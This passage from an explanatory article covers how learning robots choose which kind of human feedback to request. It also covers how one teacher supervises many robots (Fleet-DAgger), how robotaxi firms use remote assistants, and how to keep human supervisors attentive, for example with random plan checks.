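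INQUIRE can also account for the teacher's effort by dividing the expected information by the logarithm of a cost. Callaghan set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a critique. The logarithm makes the differences much smaller, so the robot will choose a demonstration over a critique if it expects about 1.9 times as much information (log 20 / log 5), even though the demonstration's cost is four times as high.

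In most of the simulated tasks, when INQUIRE ignored how much effort its requests required of the person, it asked for one demonstration and then switched to preferences. When it took that effort into account, it asked for more critiques. Averaged over all the tasks, it learned better than robots limited to one kind of input and better than a robot that always took three demonstrations before asking about preferences. Its advantage was clearest when every request started from the same situation, because a second demonstration from there would largely repeat the first.

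The simulated teacher always gave the best available answer. Further simulations in the same thesis, using a different learning method, had less favourable results for robots that chose which kind of input to receive. In a task of arranging pizza toppings, robots whose model matched the teacher's scored at least 0.998 out of 1 with demonstrations alone, and between 0.926 and 0.999 when they chose the kind of input themselves.

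Eleven people then taught the pizza task and a simulated moon landing, with ten requests per session. The robot chose the kind of input every time, so the study could not show whether choosing was better than always asking for the same kind. The study compared two ways of representing the teacher's preferences. Both worked on the pizza task, but in the landing task the robot using one of them got worse as the session went on and it relied more on preference questions. Callaghan suggests that people's answers to those questions may have been hard to learn from. The robot also had to choose from a stored set of 2,200 landings, which reduced performance in the simulations too.

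Theory gives some support for starting with demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that asking preference questions after demonstrations gives at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. The proof assumes a standard model of human error. The order also doesn't help if the robot's model lacks a relevant feature. In simulations for *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot whose model included two features but lacked a third got worse with each extra preference, because it interpreted every answer using only those two.

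Newer work, such as ASkDAgger's relabelling (2025), has mostly tried to get more from each reply. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answer ten preference questions on each of two tasks, with and without an explanation of what the robot needs to learn. This tests how human teachers respond, which INQUIRE's simulations left out.

### One teacher and many robots

A teacher can't reliably catch errors by watching when there are too many robots. If the teacher looks at each robot for two seconds in turn, each one is checked every eight seconds when there are four robots, and every 200 seconds when there are 100. An error that is visible for ten seconds before it does damage would always be seen with four robots, but only about one time in 20 with 100. People in the ThriftyDAgger study found watching just three robot arms demanding.

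If robots ask for help, the teachers' workload depends on how often the robots ask rather than how many there are. But several may ask at once, so the system has to decide which to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, simulated 100 robots that shared one policy and ten teachers. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and assigns free teachers to the robots with the highest scores. A teacher stays with a robot for at least five steps to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a teacher is free.

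The version the researchers recommend gives priority to stuck robots, which can do nothing until someone resets them, then to robots in unfamiliar situations, and then to robots that are likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, however, the software leaves stuck robots where they are, because the policy is still poor and would soon get them stuck again. The teachers instead spend their time demonstrating to a few robots, which helps every robot because they all use the same policy.

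The researchers measure success by the return on human effort, which is roughly

(teachers / robots) × (tasks completed / human time).

They count human time in hundreds of steps. If ten teachers spend 50,000 steps helping 100 robots complete 3,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 3,000/500 = 0.6. If they spend 100,000 steps and the robots complete 3,300 tasks, the return falls to 0.33. A factory that pays its teachers for the whole shift might prefer the second result.

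The recommended ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives and completed the most tasks in all three simulations, of a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. In the hand task, it also led to more resets. The policy was still poor at the end, so the hand could drop the cube again after each reset.

The advantage was small in a physical test with four robot arms pushing blocks and two people helping. People often had several equally good ways to push a block and chose one arbitrarily, so the robots were uncertain in places where they didn't need help. Hoque and colleagues also assume that teachers understand each situation perfectly and move between robots with no delay, which leaves out most of the burden of being interrupted.

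Teachers' own choices can still be useful in a large fleet. Hoque and colleagues describe earlier work by Swamy and others, in which a person supervised four robots and software learned to predict which one they would choose to help. The software then used these predictions to direct the person's attention among 12 robots.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis now use this kind of arrangement on public roads. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to remote staff. According to Waymo (2026), the largest US operator had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

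Waymo's ratio doesn't show that its cars handle the vast majority of situations without asking, although Human Progress also argues that it does. If a request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, 70 agents working around the clock could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so they could in theory ask for help about every three miles. They probably ask less often, since no staff are busy every second, but testing Human Progress's claim would require the actual request rate.

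In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their vehicles call for help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo did tell the senator in a letter that its cars ask even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Unnecessary questions are therefore fairly harmless, because the car doesn't have to wait for an answer. A high request rate would not by itself mean that the cars drive badly.

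The companies give their staff different powers. Motional's letter describes a process close to ASkDAgger's. The car stops and sends its proposed plan, and an agent approves it or suggests another path. At May Mobility, agents approve or suggest driving choices that the company has not approved in advance. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and going no faster than 10. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some Waymo staff could move a stopped car a short distance at 2 miles an hour, but had done so only in training.

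The vehicles also have to stay safe when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that its trucks would then do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. The companies all say that their vehicles also ignore dangerous advice. But the Senate report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the case. The car had already asked for guidance, so a better trigger for asking would not have helped.

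The report suggests that slow connections may be dangerous, and gives Waymo's one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff in the Philippines. That difference is small compared with the several seconds an agent needs to look at the scene and reply. A remote agent in either country is too slow to prevent an imminent crash, so Waymo leaves that to the car.

### Cars that need a watching driver

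Driver-assistance systems use the opposite arrangement. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, as sold to private owners, steers and brakes by itself, but the driver must watch constantly and take over when necessary. This is human-gated control with one teacher per robot. Supervising Waymo's weekly mileage this way would take about 950 drivers at any moment, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, compared with its 70 remote agents.

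Unlike a remote agent, a driver in the car can stop an error the car hasn't detected, but only while paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US because the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autosteer, part of Autopilot, might not prevent misuse.

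These cases don't show which arrangement is safer overall. Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems use different sensors, cover different roads and leave different amounts of driving to the software. A robotaxi company can let people stop watching only after its car can drive safely without them. The remote staff mainly get the car out of situations where it would otherwise wait.

They show even less about learning. Motional says that human-reviewed plans can become training data. It also reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. That share could fall without the cars asking about obstacles any less. With 90 requests about obstacles and 10 about other things, the share would drop to 6 per cent if the other requests rose to 1,410 while those about obstacles stayed at 90, or if requests about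 obstacles almost disappeared while the others stayed at 10.

Motional credits better lane changes and avoidance, which makes the second explanation more plausible. But it doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the agents' replies. Waymo likewise says requests per mile have fallen but gives no figures. To measure what the cars learn from their questions, a company would have to train one version with the replies and one without.

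### When people stop watching

The strongest objection to combining questions with corrections is that people will stop looking for errors once the robot usually asks. In the opening example, if the teacher relaxes and catches only a third of the 30 errors that the robot doesn't flag, the total caught falls to 80, the same as with watching alone. If the teacher catches fewer than that, adding questions makes the result worse. Pilots' attention to automated systems has fallen below that level. The unflagged errors may also be harder to spot, because the robot looks sure of itself when it makes them.

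It is therefore risky to rely on the teacher to answer questions while casually watching everything else. Random questions are a better use of the teacher's time. If the robot shows its plan one time in five when it is confident, and the teacher judges those plans correctly, these questions will catch about six of the 30 unflagged errors. That brings the total to about 76, almost as many as full-time watching would catch, and the teacher can do other things between questions.

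Random questions also help the designer estimate how many mistakes the robot fails to ask about. If a teacher checks a random 200 of 1,000 plans that the robot was confident in and finds four bad ones, there are probably about 16 more among the 800 that nobody checked. The designer can use this estimate, rather than how rarely the robot asks, to decide whether it is ready to work with less supervision.

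The teacher may still start approving plans without reading them, especially if nearly all of them are good. The designer can test for this by occasionally including a plan known to be bad, provided the robot won't carry it out. Reviewing plans doesn't work for a car at 60 miles an hour, because there is no time to do it. A car that depends on its driver has to check that the driver is looking at the road, and slow down or stop safely if they aren't.
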